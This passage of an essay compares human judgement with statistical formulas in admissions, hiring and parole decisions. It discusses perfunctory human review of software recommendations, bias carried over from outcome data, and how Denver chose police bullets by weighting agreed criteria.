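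Institutions can also set up a review that hardly counts as one. An officer who has to approve 200 files in a day has under three minutes for each, even without a break, and probably has to give a written reason only when disagreeing with the software. Recht warns that decision-support systems wear down expertise and cause fatigue. Someone who spends years approving recommendations gets little practice at deciding, and may be poorly prepared to step in when the software fails. The officer's signature then suggests to the applicant that a human made the decision, although in practice the software did.

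Reviewing only selected cases avoids much of this problem. If the officer sees only the files of applicants who appeal and supply new facts, such as a hospital letter, a larger share of those applicants should be true exceptions. In the example with 100 applicants, overrides that included all five exceptions improved the results when there were ten overrides in total, but not when there were 20.

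### What the accuracy figures leave out

All these comparisons judge predictions against a result, which may be a poor standard. In the hiring studies, "job performance" meant supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate women unfairly low, the formula that best predicts their ratings will also rate women unfairly low, and will be counted as accurate. Dawes admitted that researchers mostly predict short-term results, such as grades, but replied that in 25 years critics had failed to produce a study in which experts were better at predicting something more important. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that admissions officers can foresee a whole career, though it doesn't show that formulas can.

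Past discrimination can enter a formula in a similar way. Suppose 20% of released prisoners from each of two districts reoffend, but the police catch half of those in one district and a quarter of those in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 10% and 5%, and a formula that uses them will rate people from the first district as twice as likely to reoffend. A parole board that reads the same records may make the same mistake. Burgess hoped his points system would be fairer than the boards of his day. A formula is at least easier to check, because anyone who has it can change the district and run it again.

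Critics also say that people adapt to changing conditions and formulas don't. Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence for this in hiring. They point out that the qualities of a good manager have stayed much the same for decades, and that a formula keeps working unless a fact that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them. If an expert notices a change, the employer can alter the weights for everyone. This argument is convincing for slow changes in familiar jobs, but less so if a measure suddenly stops being informative. That might happen to the quality of application essays once applicants can have AI write them, and a formula would keep giving credit for good essays until a person noticed the problem.

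We also can't tell from a method's accuracy whether the college treated the applicant with respect, who answers for a mistake, or how much allowance a bad year deserves. These are reasons to keep people involved even where they predict worse, but people can be involved without weighing every case by instinct. Dawes describes how Denver settled a bitter dispute in the 1970s about which bullets its police should carry, after politicians had argued about ballistics and ballistics experts about policy.

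Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the two questions. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers came down to stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points. The policymakers couldn't agree on which mattered most, so the researchers weighted them equally and added up the ratings. The bullet with the highest total was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one the police were using, and the city council accepted it. A college that worked this way would have to decide, before it opened any applicant's file, how much allowance to make for a parent's illness, and its officers would have to defend that choice in public.
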